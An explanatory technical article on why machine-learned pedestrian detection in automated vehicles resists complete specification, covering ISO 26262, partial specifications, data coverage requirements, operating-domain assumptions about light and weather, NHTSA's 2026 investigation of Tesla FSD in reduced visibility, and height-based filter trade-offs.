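# Partial specifications and data coverage requirements for machine-learned perception in automated driving

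## What is a specification, and why can none be completed for recognising a pedestrian?

A specification is a written statement of which inputs a component must handle and which outputs are correct for them. Safety engineers for road vehicles derive specifications from an analysis of what could go wrong on the road, then check the finished component against them. This process does not work for the software that recognises pedestrians in an automated vehicle, which is usually a machine-learned model, because nobody has written down in full what makes a region of a camera image a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes replacing the missing specification with a partial one, which constrains the outputs without fixing all of them, and a set of requirements on the data from which the component learns.

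A perception component is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 12 m ahead". According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), automated vehicles typically carry at least cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), and software fuses their signals into a model of the surroundings. That model usually contains a list of road users and other movable objects, which the planning software uses to decide where to drive. The list can be wrong about an object's state (a speed estimate that is too low), existence (a road user missing from the list) or class (a pedestrian entered as a cyclist).

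Mathematically, the component is a function F: I → O from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O. The simplest version is a yes-or-no classifier that determines whether any given camera image contains a pedestrian. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that computes F. In supervised learning, developers collect a finite number of images, people label each one with the correct answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a general-purpose model, such as a deep neural network, to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A close match on these images does not guarantee correct outputs on others.

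The inputs the component has to handle depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light and traffic conditions for which engineers design a driving system. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) places the ODD near the start of the requirements work. The ODD determines which situations the vehicle can meet. Analysts assess the crash risk in those situations and use that assessment to derive what perception has to deliver. For pedestrians, the resulting requirements would list the states to perceive (pose, extent, movement, activity) and the features that affect perception, such as illumination, occlusion and clothing. They would also give a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing. Engineers can write all of this down, but a programmer who had it would still not know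 which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

### ISO 26262 and the V model

ISO 26262 is the prominent standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Hazards that arise without a malfunction fall under a later standard, ISO 21448. The first edition of ISO 26262, published in November 2011, adapted the general industrial standard IEC 61508 for road vehicles. ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers following it begin with a hazard analysis and set a safety goal for each hazard, for instance that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. They then refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements.

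Each safety goal receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and the requirements beneath the goal inherit it. For software, the level determines how rigorously people must work, on the theory that enough rigour makes the remaining risk acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, and each method has a degree of recommendation for each level. For example, the standard makes no recommendation about running independent software paths in parallel at levels A and B, recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D.

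Engineers draw the process as a V. The description of the system becomes more detailed down the left arm, from safety requirements through architecture to individual units, and each layer is the specification for the one below. Reviewers verify that each new layer refines the previous one, adding detail without contradicting it or introducing unrequested behaviour. Testers work up the right arm, checking the units, then the assembled software, then the whole system, each against the layer at the same height on the left. This work produces a safety case, a documented argument that traces the implementation back to the hazards. If a layer doesn't state the required behaviour, the trace breaks because the next layer can't be checked against it.

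### Complete and partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on input and output together. A function F meets the specification if

∀ I ∈ **I**: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

For every input I that satisfies the precondition, I and the output F(I) must together satisfy the postcondition. Inputs that satisfy the precondition are called legal, and the specification does not constrain F's output for any others. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification allows at least one and may allow several for some inputs.

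A simple specification for a laser rangefinder can be complete. The input is the time t between the pulse and its echo, the precondition is t > 0, and the postcondition is that the output distance equals c·t/2, where c is the speed of light. Every legal t then has one correct answer. A specification for the pedestrian classifier would be partial if it counted every image as legal and only required the answer "no" when the object in the image is eight feet tall or more. The classifier would have to answer "no" for a lamp post, but could give either answer for anything shorter than eight feet.

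A complete specification can still be wrong. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) describes an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. This rule gives an answer for every acceleration. But in a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. As far as Spanfelner and colleagues could tell, the airbag had been implemented as specified. The designers' definition put the pothole in the same class as a crash, although the airbag needed to treat them differently.

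### Why "pedestrian" resists a complete rule

Spanfelner and colleagues, at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, regarded the airbag as a milder case than object recognition. Engineers need a model of the relevant part of the world to turn a safety goal into a specification. For anti-lock brakes, physics provides a model that is complete enough. For object recognition, engineers know that every object belongs to some class, but they can only give examples of which objects belong to which classes. In their 2012 paper, Spanfelner and colleagues call such models "underspecified".

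This leaves a gap in the left arm of the V. The requirements above the gap concern vehicles and people, while those below it concern a general-purpose learning machine that would look much the same if it sorted fruit. The machine becomes specific to driving only when its parameters are tuned, late in development. Engineers can still test the lower layers and show that each artificial neuron behaves as it should, but this has no bearing on whether the vehicle brakes for a child. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that underspecified models leave classic verification "largely ineffective with respect to safety goals".

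Their reason was the number and complexity of real objects. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, gave a different and more ambitious reason. A vehicle moves through a human world, so it has to perceive human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. They suggested that this kind of perception may therefore be "inherently unspecifiable". "Identify pedestrians" is still a good high-level requirement, and an engineer can trace it to a hazard, but it cannot be fully refined into more detailed requirements.

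The evidence comes from the study of concepts. A specification of "pedestrian" would be complete if the concept could be defined by conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, and if software could check every condition in an image. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the view that complex concepts have such definitions, with "unmarried eligible male human" for "bachelor" as the stock example. But few successful definitions exist, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that experiments count against the idea that people use definitions at all when they categorise things. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the members of a category may share only overlapping "family resemblances", and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed the idea into a theory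 of categorisation. On prototype theories, people compare a new object with an average or most typical member, and on exemplar theories, with all the cases they remember.

*Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (Rouder and Ratcliff, 2006), which the Waterloo paper cites, supports that paper's argument less than a reader might expect. It reviewed experiments and found that the data favour neither theory exclusively. People used rules when the stimuli were easy to confuse and stored examples when they were distinct. It suggests that categorisation tends to start with rules and shift towards examples as people learn which features matter. Vague category boundaries do not refute rule-based theories either. *REFRESH*, a paper on models of categorisation, cites work in which averaging over several all-or-nothing rules, when it is uncertain which of them holds, also produces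 graded categories.

Experiments on categorisation concern how people sort things, and a complete rule for pedestrians could exist even if no human used it. Engineers could stipulate one, such as "any person on foot or in a wheelchair", but this would not give a programmer a complete rule, because "person" has no complete definition in pixels either (the grounding problem). So the case for unspecifiability is practical. No one has a complete rule that runs on images, or a method for finding one. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) supports that more modest claim. According to the paper, robustness to small disturbances of the input has a natural mathematical formulation, whereas it is unclear how to formalise the requirement that perception detect all and only the things that matter for control. Hoss and colleagues also report that perception is "said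 to be not fully specifiable", but they cite the Waterloo group for it, so their review adds no independent evidence.

For safety engineering, it is enough that nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. Even if such a rule exists, a reviewer cannot check a design against it unless it is written down.

### Why the training data cannot serve as the specification

If examples have to supply what rules cannot, the natural choice is to use the labelled data as the specification. Each labelled image specifies the output for one input. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* treats the training data as an implicit specification and warns that someone must then establish that the data are correct and complete.

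A specification in the sense of the formula above covers every legal input, of which there may be infinitely many, while a data set is finite and covers only the inputs it contains. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even databases with thousands of hours of driving contain only a very small part of all possible driving situations. They illustrate the danger of relying on limited data with a set of points that a straight line fits well. But the points come from a sine curve, so the line is badly wrong further along, and changing its slope would not fix this.

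There is no guarantee that a finite sample represents what the vehicle will meet. The model may also have learned incidental details of the training set, and road conditions drift away from those in the data. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative sample will contain few of them. A developer who wants the model to do well on them has to deliberately give them more weight than their natural frequency, and must base that decision on something other than the data.

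Training does not count as verification either. A model is trained to agree with its training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so this agreement is no evidence that it meets the safety goal. Separate test images help because they can be used to estimate the error rate. But Salay and colleagues point out that this estimate has only a statistical guarantee, and that even an accurate estimate may differ from the error rate over a finite stretch of driving.

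### How many of the standard's methods still apply

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on the loss. They took the verification and testing methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and asked of each method m whether engineers could still apply it under a given condition. C(m) is 1 if they could and 0 if not. Each method also has a weight R(m, a), which is 1 if the standard recommends the method at integrity level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score for the level is

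S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

with both sums running over all methods of the type in question. Suppose a level had three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and one of the heavy methods dropped out. The score would be 3/5, or 0.60. Averaging over the four levels gave these results:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

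A model is interpretable if people can read its inner workings, as with a small decision tree but not a large neural network. Losing the specification removes half of the weighted methods in both columns. Losing interpretability removes three quarters of verification, because people cannot walk through or inspect a model they cannot read. It hardly affects testing, which mostly relies on inputs and outputs.

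Both conditions apply to a neural network for pedestrian recognition, but the table has no row for the combination. If a method that is unusable under either condition alone remains unusable under both, the scores for the combination can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These figures measure whether methods apply, not how well they work, so a testing score of 0.52 does not mean that testing finds half the faults it otherwise would or that the vehicle is half as safe. The scores rest on the two authors' yes-or-no judgements and on a convention that counts strong recommendations double. The reported standard deviations, 0.03 at most, describe the spread across the four integrity levels, not the uncertainty of the judgements. The scores also belong to the 2011 edition, which a second edition replaced in 2018, and they do not show how much applicability a partial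 specification would restore.

Some of the misfit between the standard and machine learning has little to do with pedestrians. Salay and colleagues found in 2017 that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine-learned components at all, because they assume there is program code to work on. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network, and its absence poses little danger. The missing specification is a more serious problem, because so many of the remaining methods need one to check against.

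### Whether to learn at all

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers assess each safety requirement before any learning starts, and that they must program any requirement that a programmed component can acceptably implement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" does not qualify, because no one has the full set of conditions for being a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, in their view, because lidar, radar and signal processing can detect obstacles without a definition of a person. If one component has to meet both requirements, the developers can split it and program the obstacle part.

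Developers can sometimes avoid having to specify what a pedestrian is by requiring the system to detect every obstacle. Pedestrians are obstacles, so this stricter requirement is enough for a vehicle that only has to avoid hitting people. It is insufficient when the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must choose between them, because it then matters which of them is a person.

An "obstacle" can be specified only after someone has decided what counts as one. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss a radar-based emergency brake that may take a drink can or a gully cover for a car, because its radar does not register height. Braking for a can is itself a hazard when another vehicle follows close behind, so detecting too many obstacles is conservative only where false alarms do no harm. An engineer can still specify "obstacle" by fixing a minimum size and height, but there is no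 similar set of measurements for "pedestrian".

### What replaces the complete specification

For requirements that do need learning, Salay and Czarnecki rewrite the clause of ISO 26262 that demands software safety requirements. In their version the developers must supply two things:

- the strongest partial behavioural specification of each software safety requirement;
- a data set requirements specification, which states what the training, validation and test data must contain.

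They also extend the clause on checking requirements, so that reviewers must confirm that both documents together adequately cover the software's input domain. This check compensates for accepting an incomplete specification. These changes apply only to functions whose failure could violate a safety requirement. If a detector outputs a box around an object and a class label, but only the box matters for safety, the changes don't apply to the label.

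A partial specification applies to every legal input but leaves many outputs undetermined, whereas labelled data specify the exact output for only finitely many inputs. The coverage check is meant to find regions of the input domain that neither covers well. The "strongest" partial specification leaves as little as possible for learning to determine. An assessor will find it hard to verify that a specification is the strongest, since a stronger constraint may exist that nobody has thought of.

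Both documents also describe a single component, while the safety requirements of an automated vehicle concern the whole system. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration with the supplier DENSO, later offered a template for an argument connecting system-level safety requirements to the performance a perception component must reach.

A partial specification can be a logical formula, but a formal outline that any image of a pedestrian must fit would also count. Salay and Czarnecki set four requirements for whatever specification language the developers choose. A specification must be an abstraction that stands for a large and possibly infinite set of cases, which rules out a bare list of examples. It must be formal, so that there is no dispute about which set it stands for, which rules out ordinary prose. It must support automated reasoning, so that a computer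 can answer queries and draw inferences from it. It must also be interpretable, so that a person who studies it can grasp the limits of the set and be confident about what lies inside. Without this last requirement, a trained neural network could arguably serve as its own specification, since it covers infinitely many images and has an exact mathematical meaning, and checking the network against itself would always succeed.

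## What may a perception component assume about light, weather and the scene?

A perception component's precondition is a set of assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers often call this kind of specification a contract, in which the component must deliver a stated performance (the guarantee) if the assumptions hold. The laser rangefinder needed only the assumption t > 0, which a programmer can check in one line of code. A pedestrian detector needs assumptions about daylight, fog, snow and distance, which are harder to state and much harder to check.

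*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard requirements-engineering notation D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the domain assumptions D hold, a system that meets the specification S also satisfies the requirement R. In the paper's example of automated braking, R is that people can cross the road safely, S is that the system detects the pedestrian crossing and brakes for it, and D includes the assumption that the crossing is visible. If a parked lorry hides the crossing, a detector that works as designed may report nothing, and the requirement fails even though there is no mistake in the software.

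Contracts can also be chained. In *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki splits the safety argument for an automated vehicle into one part for perception and another for planning and control. The perception engineers rely on assumptions about the ODD and guarantee a level of performance. The planning engineers assume that level of performance, make further assumptions about the brakes, the steering and the ODD, and guarantee how the vehicle will drive.

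A contract is stronger when its assumptions are weaker, because the guarantee then covers more situations. A detector that only has to work at noon on a dry, empty road would easily meet its contract but be of little use. Engineers therefore want the weakest assumptions under which they can still meet the guarantee.

### Pedestrians within 10 metres

Czarnecki gives a sample safety requirement for perception, which divides into assumptions and guarantees as follows:

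| Clause | Role |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian is on the roadway | Assumption |
| The pedestrian is within 10 m | Assumption |
| The vehicle is within its ODD conditions | Assumption |
| The perception-reaction delay is at most 0.5 s | Guarantee |
| The probability of missing the pedestrian is at most 10⁻⁹ | Guarantee |
| The reported location is accurate to ±0.5 m or better | Guarantee |

The 10 m range logically belongs to the "if" half of the requirement, although in everyday speech it sounds like part of the guarantee because a longer range makes a better detector. A detector that misses someone on the pavement, or someone on the road 11 m away, has not violated the requirement.

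The range comes from the distance the vehicle needs to stop. Czarnecki makes the detection range equal to the stopping sight distance plus a buffer. The stopping sight distance is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking, so

d = v·T + v²/(2a) + b

where v is the speed, T the delay, a the deceleration and b the buffer. Suppose d is 10 m, T is 0.5 s and b is 1.5 m. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a plausible value for hard braking on a dry road, the highest speed that satisfies the equation is about 29 km/h. At 4 m/s², as on a wet road, it is about 23 km/h, and at 1 m/s², as on ice, about 13 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h on the dry road would need a detection range of about 22 m. The sample requirement is therefore adequate only for slow driving, and Czarnecki presents it as dependent on the scenario. The calculation also shows why the assumptions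 have to cover more than what affects the sensors. Ice may hardly change the camera image, but it changes how far away the detector has to find people.

Czarnecki gives no unit for the probability of 10⁻⁹, which could apply to each pedestrian, each image or each hour of driving. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so 10⁻⁹ per image would allow about 108,000 times as many failures as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing could hardly confirm so low a rate with any of these units. Safety would require this rate, but a learned component may not be able to achieve it. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki concluded around 2019 that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, but he thought machine learning was useful for anticipating and reducing risk over a longer horizon.

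A further difficulty with all three assumptions in the table is that they concern facts about the world, whereas Salay and Czarnecki's formula places the precondition on the input I, which for a camera is an array of pixels. The component has no direct access to whether a pedestrian is on the roadway, whether the distance is under 10 m or whether the weather is within the ODD, and its designers cannot assume that the pixels reveal these facts. Light is the clearest example of how much the pixels and the facts can differ.

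### Light in the scene and exposure in the image

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, measured in lux. Direct sunlight can exceed 50,000 lux, while a full moon gives a fraction of one lux. An engineer can easily write an assumption such as "at least 2,000 lux at road level" and check it with a light meter. The perception component, however, receives pixel values, and these depend on several other quantities. For a matte surface, the value of a pixel is roughly proportional to

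ρ·E·t·g / N²

where E is the illuminance on the surface, ρ the fraction of light it reflects, t the exposure time, g the electronic gain and N the f-number of the lens. The relation holds until the pixel saturates, after which more light makes no difference. Cameras usually adjust t and g automatically to suit the image as a whole, so the illuminance alone does not determine whether a particular pedestrian is well exposed.

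An image may contain very little information about a person in a dark coat at dusk, even when the illuminance and the average brightness of the image both satisfy the assumption. If the coat reflects 5% of the light and a pale jacket reflects 50%, the jacket sends ten times as much light to the camera under the same illuminance. When the exposure is set for the sky and the road, the coat may appear as a nearly black patch in which sensor noise hides the person's outline.

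Glare makes the image poor even though there is plenty of light. A low sun shining into the lens saturates the pixels around it, and light scattered inside the lens reduces contrast elsewhere. Headlights can improve or worsen the image. A vehicle's own headlights may light a pedestrian well on a road with almost no ambient light, but their light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a person 60 m away receives about one thirty-sixth as much as a person 10 m away. An oncoming car's headlights may cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which makes people standing beside the beam look darker.

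The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defined poor visibility for its investigation of Tesla. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that inhibit the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, windscreen wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The definition does not use lux, and a dark road does not count as reduced visibility if the headlights are good enough.

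This definition suits an investigation, because it picks out cases where the system had trouble. It would not work as an assumption in a contract, because a manufacturer who guaranteed correct classification except where conditions inhibit correct classification would have guaranteed nothing. An assumption is useful only if someone can determine whether it holds without first knowing whether the component succeeded.

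It can help to state separate assumptions for the scene and the image. The scene assumption would give ranges of illuminance, sun angle and visibility in metres, and engineers would use it to choose roads, tests and data. The image assumption might limit the share of saturated pixels in the part of the image that shows the road, which software can compute for every frame. Both are needed, because an image taken in fog may have ordinary brightness and no saturated pixels but fail to show a pedestrian 30 m away. Someone must then show that the camera produces an image that meets the image assumption for every scene that meets the scene assumption. Czarnecki regards choosing sensor properties such as range, resolution and sensitivity as a mature engineering discipline, but adds that developers must still assess how sensor noise and artefacts affect the learning algorithm.

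A specification can also require invariance to light, meaning that a change in light should not change the component's output. This is compatible with an assumption about light, which sets the range the component has to handle. The invariance then applies throughout that range.

### Light levels in braking tests

Rules for automatic emergency braking give exact light levels that a contract could copy. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, was published in May 2024 and originally gave manufacturers of most new light vehicles until September 2029 to comply. Its pedestrian tests are run in daylight of at least 2,000 lux and in darkness of at most 0.2 lux with the vehicle's headlights on. UN Regulation No. 152, which entered into force in January 2020, adopted a condition of at least 2,000 lux of daylight for its pedestrian tests, without sunlight blinding the sensors.

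These figures set the conditions for a repeatable test and do not limit where a car may drive. A car that passes at 2,000 lux will also meet pedestrians at 50 lux under street lamps, and its owner has no means of measuring the light and no instruction to stop driving at dusk. UN Regulation No. 152 accepts that a system may not reach the required performance outside the test conditions, but it forbids the system to switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy there.

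A contract that copied the test condition as its assumption would therefore exclude much of the driving that the vehicle does. The daylight and darkness tests of FMVSS No. 127 also leave a wide gap between 0.2 and 2,000 lux. A system that passes at both ends may still fail in between, because dusk has difficulties of its own, such as a bright sky above a dark road. The darkness tests also involve headlights, and the ambient reading of 0.2 lux does not include the light they cast on the pedestrian.

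### When an assumption fails

A contract that assumes clear air is an "if-then" statement, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a detector that misses every pedestrian in thick fog still satisfies it. But the vehicle is still moving, and the detector still produces an output, which may look the same as on a clear day. Salay and Czarnecki write that when the precondition is violated, the output "cannot be trusted". Something other than the contract has to detect the violation and respond to it.

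They propose checking for errors during operation, either inside the component or in a separate monitor. The monitor would meet a high integrity level, disable the function when it finds an error, and bring the system to a safe state. The safe state depends on the type of automation. With driver assistance or conditional automation, a person has to take over, while a highly automated shuttle has to handle the situation itself, for instance by stopping. A contract that assumes clear air is therefore incomplete as a safety measure until developers decide who or what takes over when the air is no longer clear.

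Some ODD conditions are easy to monitor. A clock gives the time of day, and a map with satellite positioning gives the road type and geographic area. Weather and visibility are harder, particularly if the monitor uses the camera whose performance is in doubt. Developers may well train a fog monitor on example images because they cannot write down a rule for recognising fog. The monitor then has the same specification problem as the component it checks. A lidar or a dedicated visibility sensor would give more independent evidence, at additional cost.

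The ODD is fixed at design time, but a vehicle's abilities can change during a journey. In 2018, Ian Colwell and colleagues at Waterloo therefore proposed a restricted operational domain (ROD), the part of the ODD in which the vehicle can still operate safely with the equipment that is working. In the architecture that Czarnecki outlines, a system supervisor contains a health monitor, a ROD manager, a ROD monitor and a configurator for the system's functions. If a headlight fails, the health monitor reports the fault, and the ROD manager removes unlit roads at night from the permitted domain. The ROD monitor then compares the surroundings with this smaller domain. The vehicle could continue in daylight but would have to change its route or stop after dark.

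This approach depends on someone working out in advance which abilities each part of the ODD requires. It also works better for faults that equipment can report than for problems that arise while every sensor appears to be working. Czarnecki lists a miscalibrated camera, insects splattered on a lidar, a new shape of car and an unfamiliar pedestrian pose among the things that can make operation differ from development. A health monitor might detect the first two, but the last two can occur in perfect weather with all equipment working.

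An individual scene may also be difficult while all the broad ODD conditions hold. Czarnecki suggests several measurable stand-ins for difficulty:

- range and scale, meaning how far away an object is and how large it appears;
- the level of occlusion;
- atmospheric visibility and illumination;
- clutter and crowding.

Developers can compare these measures with the detector's accuracy on test images and with the confidence it reports. If accuracy falls sharply once more than half of a pedestrian is hidden, for example, they have reason to set the assumption's limit there. His group built a synthetic data set to measure the effects of varying occlusion, depth, rain, clouds and puddles. Such measurements are easy in simulation because the simulator records where every pedestrian is. On the road, nobody can compute how much of an undetected pedestrian is hidden. Occlusion is therefore well suited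 to planning tests but poorly suited to run-time checks, while ambient light is suitable for both.

When a test reveals a failure, engineers also have to decide whether the component or the assumption is at fault. Bennaceur and colleagues used a driving simulator to search for scenes in which an automated braking system failed to brake. They found failures with child pedestrians who appeared small, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Their method keeps a failure for analysis only if the scene is physically plausible and within the intended domain. They treat extreme fog as a sign that the domain assumptions need clearer limits. After a valid failure, engineers may change the system, refine the requirement or revise the assumptions.

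Narrowing an assumption is legitimate when the vehicle will stay out of the excluded conditions. A developer can reasonably exclude extreme fog if the vehicle can recognise it and stop, but not small children, because they will still cross the road. Since narrowing an assumption is also the easiest way to stop counting a failure without fixing it, a reviewer should ask what will keep the vehicle within the new assumption.

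### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

A current investigation in the United States concerns this kind of check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to detect the road ahead, and the driver must remain ready to intervene. When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise when visibility was too poor for the cameras. In contract terms, this system monitors an assumption, and the driver is the fallback.

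NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which summarizes the first phase, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators found that in the crashes they reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

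The broader claim that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility or to warn drivers appropriately remains an allegation. NHTSA writes that the incident data "raise concerns" about it. Nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails without a count of the times it worked. Tesla also described limitations in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

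Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already received it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had received it. NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis (2026) adds six recent incidents that may be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at an estimated 3,203,754, which does not mean that investigators have found a fault in each of them.

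The latest official step is NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026, in which the agency still uses the term "alleged defect". Tesla was given until 12 August to reply. Many of the questions would help an engineer write the missing contract. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions FSD recognises and continues to drive in, which cause it to hand over control, and which it cannot recognise at all. It requests the maximum detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscurant after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue an alert.

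NHTSA also asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets used for two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust they contain. These questions suggest that the failsafe is a learned classifier. NHTSA also asks about any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused. A less sensitive failsafe interrupts fewer journeys but may miss dangerous conditions more often.

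The driver also needs to know these assumptions. NHTSA quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether this matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. A driver who believed the post would have no reason to take over in fog before an alert appeared. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed one degradation alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

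### Working out what the controller needs

The assumptions discussed so far concern what the surroundings must provide for perception. Engineers can also start with the controller and work out what perception must provide for it, as the stopping-distance calculation did for a single number.

Czarnecki applies the idea to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that includes a safe following distance. The rules assume perfect perception. A perception error has no effect on safety if the rules allow exactly the same actions in the reported situation as in the true one. To handle uncertainty, perception can report a set of credible situations, and the planner may choose only an action that is safe in all of them. For example, if the object ahead could be either a moving vehicle or a stationary obstacle, the planner has to prepare to stop.

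The requirements therefore differ between distinctions. In Czarnecki's example, perception must determine whether anything obstructs the lane, and its distance to within 5 cm, at a level of 10⁻⁹ for all of the driving time. It must also tell a vehicle from a static obstruction, with distance to within 25 cm and speed to within 0.5 m/s, but only at a level of 10⁻⁴ for 90% of the time. Both requirements apply only within ODD conditions, so they still depend on the assumptions about light and weather.

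In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues published a method that automates the backward step and leaves the neural network out of the analysis. Given a model of the controller and the vehicle and a safety property, it computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that guarantees the property. They demonstrated it on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Engineers can use the assumption as a run-time monitor or to derive requirements for training and testing.

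In the same year, Angello Astorga and colleagues presented a related method that computes "perception contracts", which describe the perception errors a controller can tolerate without leaving its safe states. They derived contracts from finite sets of images for a lane-tracking vehicle and for a farm robot that follows rows of crops, and found that the contracts generalised well to test images. But good results on a finite set of images do not prove that the contracts hold for all images, as a full specification would require.

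Both methods depend on an accurate model of the controller and the vehicle. The demonstrations involved quantities such as the distance from a centre line, which are much simpler than a list of all the road users at a junction. Engineers also cannot tell from an assumption about outputs in which light or weather a particular network will satisfy it.

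## Which conditions can settle whether an object is a pedestrian?

Once assumptions have limited the inputs, the specification must constrain the outputs. For the yes-or-no pedestrian classifier F, two kinds of condition can do this. A sufficient condition is one that only pedestrians meet, so an object that meets it must be a pedestrian. A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian meets, so an object that fails it cannot be a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki write the two as constraints on F:

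I ⊨ C_suf ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ I ⊨ C_nec

Under the lower constraint, F must answer "no" to every image that does not meet the necessary condition.

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is a height under 8 feet (2.44 m). In the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues had set the limit at 9 feet (2.74 m) and suggested using it to filter out false alarms.

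Together the conditions enclose the class from inside and outside. Let S be the set of images that meet the sufficient condition, P the images that really show pedestrians, and N the images that meet the necessary condition. If both conditions are true of pedestrians, then

S ⊆ P ⊆ N

The rules settle every image inside S and every image outside N, and learning has to settle the rest. With these two conditions, the rest is a large set that includes people who are sitting, bending down or partly hidden, along with dogs, litter bins and parked cars, all under 8 feet tall. Engineers can shrink this set by adding conditions, since an object is a pedestrian if it meets any one sufficient condition and is not one if it fails any one necessary condition. The specification would be complete if S and N coincided.

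However, each new condition brings its own exceptions. If ten necessary conditions each wrongly exclude 0.1% of pedestrians, together they may exclude up to 1%. Conditions can also contradict each other. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m) tall. If he had stood in the road, he would have met the sufficient condition but failed the 8-foot one, so F would have had to output both "yes" and "no". Even a partial specification must not require that. A 9-foot limit, about an inch above his height, would have avoided the contradiction.

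### What a height filter gains and loses

On a hypothetical test drive, a car passes 950 pedestrians. Its detector reports 1,000, of which 900 are real and 100 are false alarms, such as lamp posts and tree trunks. Engineers then add a filter that deletes every report of an object whose estimated height reaches the limit.

| | No filter | 9-foot limit | 8-foot limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 900 | 899 | 898 |
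| Pedestrians missed | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| False alarms | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 90.0% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The 8-foot filter removes 40 false alarms, but it also turns two correct detections into misses. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the filter is worth having only if 40 > 2k, which means k < 20. Lowering the limit from 9 feet to 8 removes ten more false alarms but misses one more pedestrian, which is worthwhile only if k < 10. When a false alarm causes a moment of unnecessary braking and a miss may cause a death, k is probably much higher than 20.

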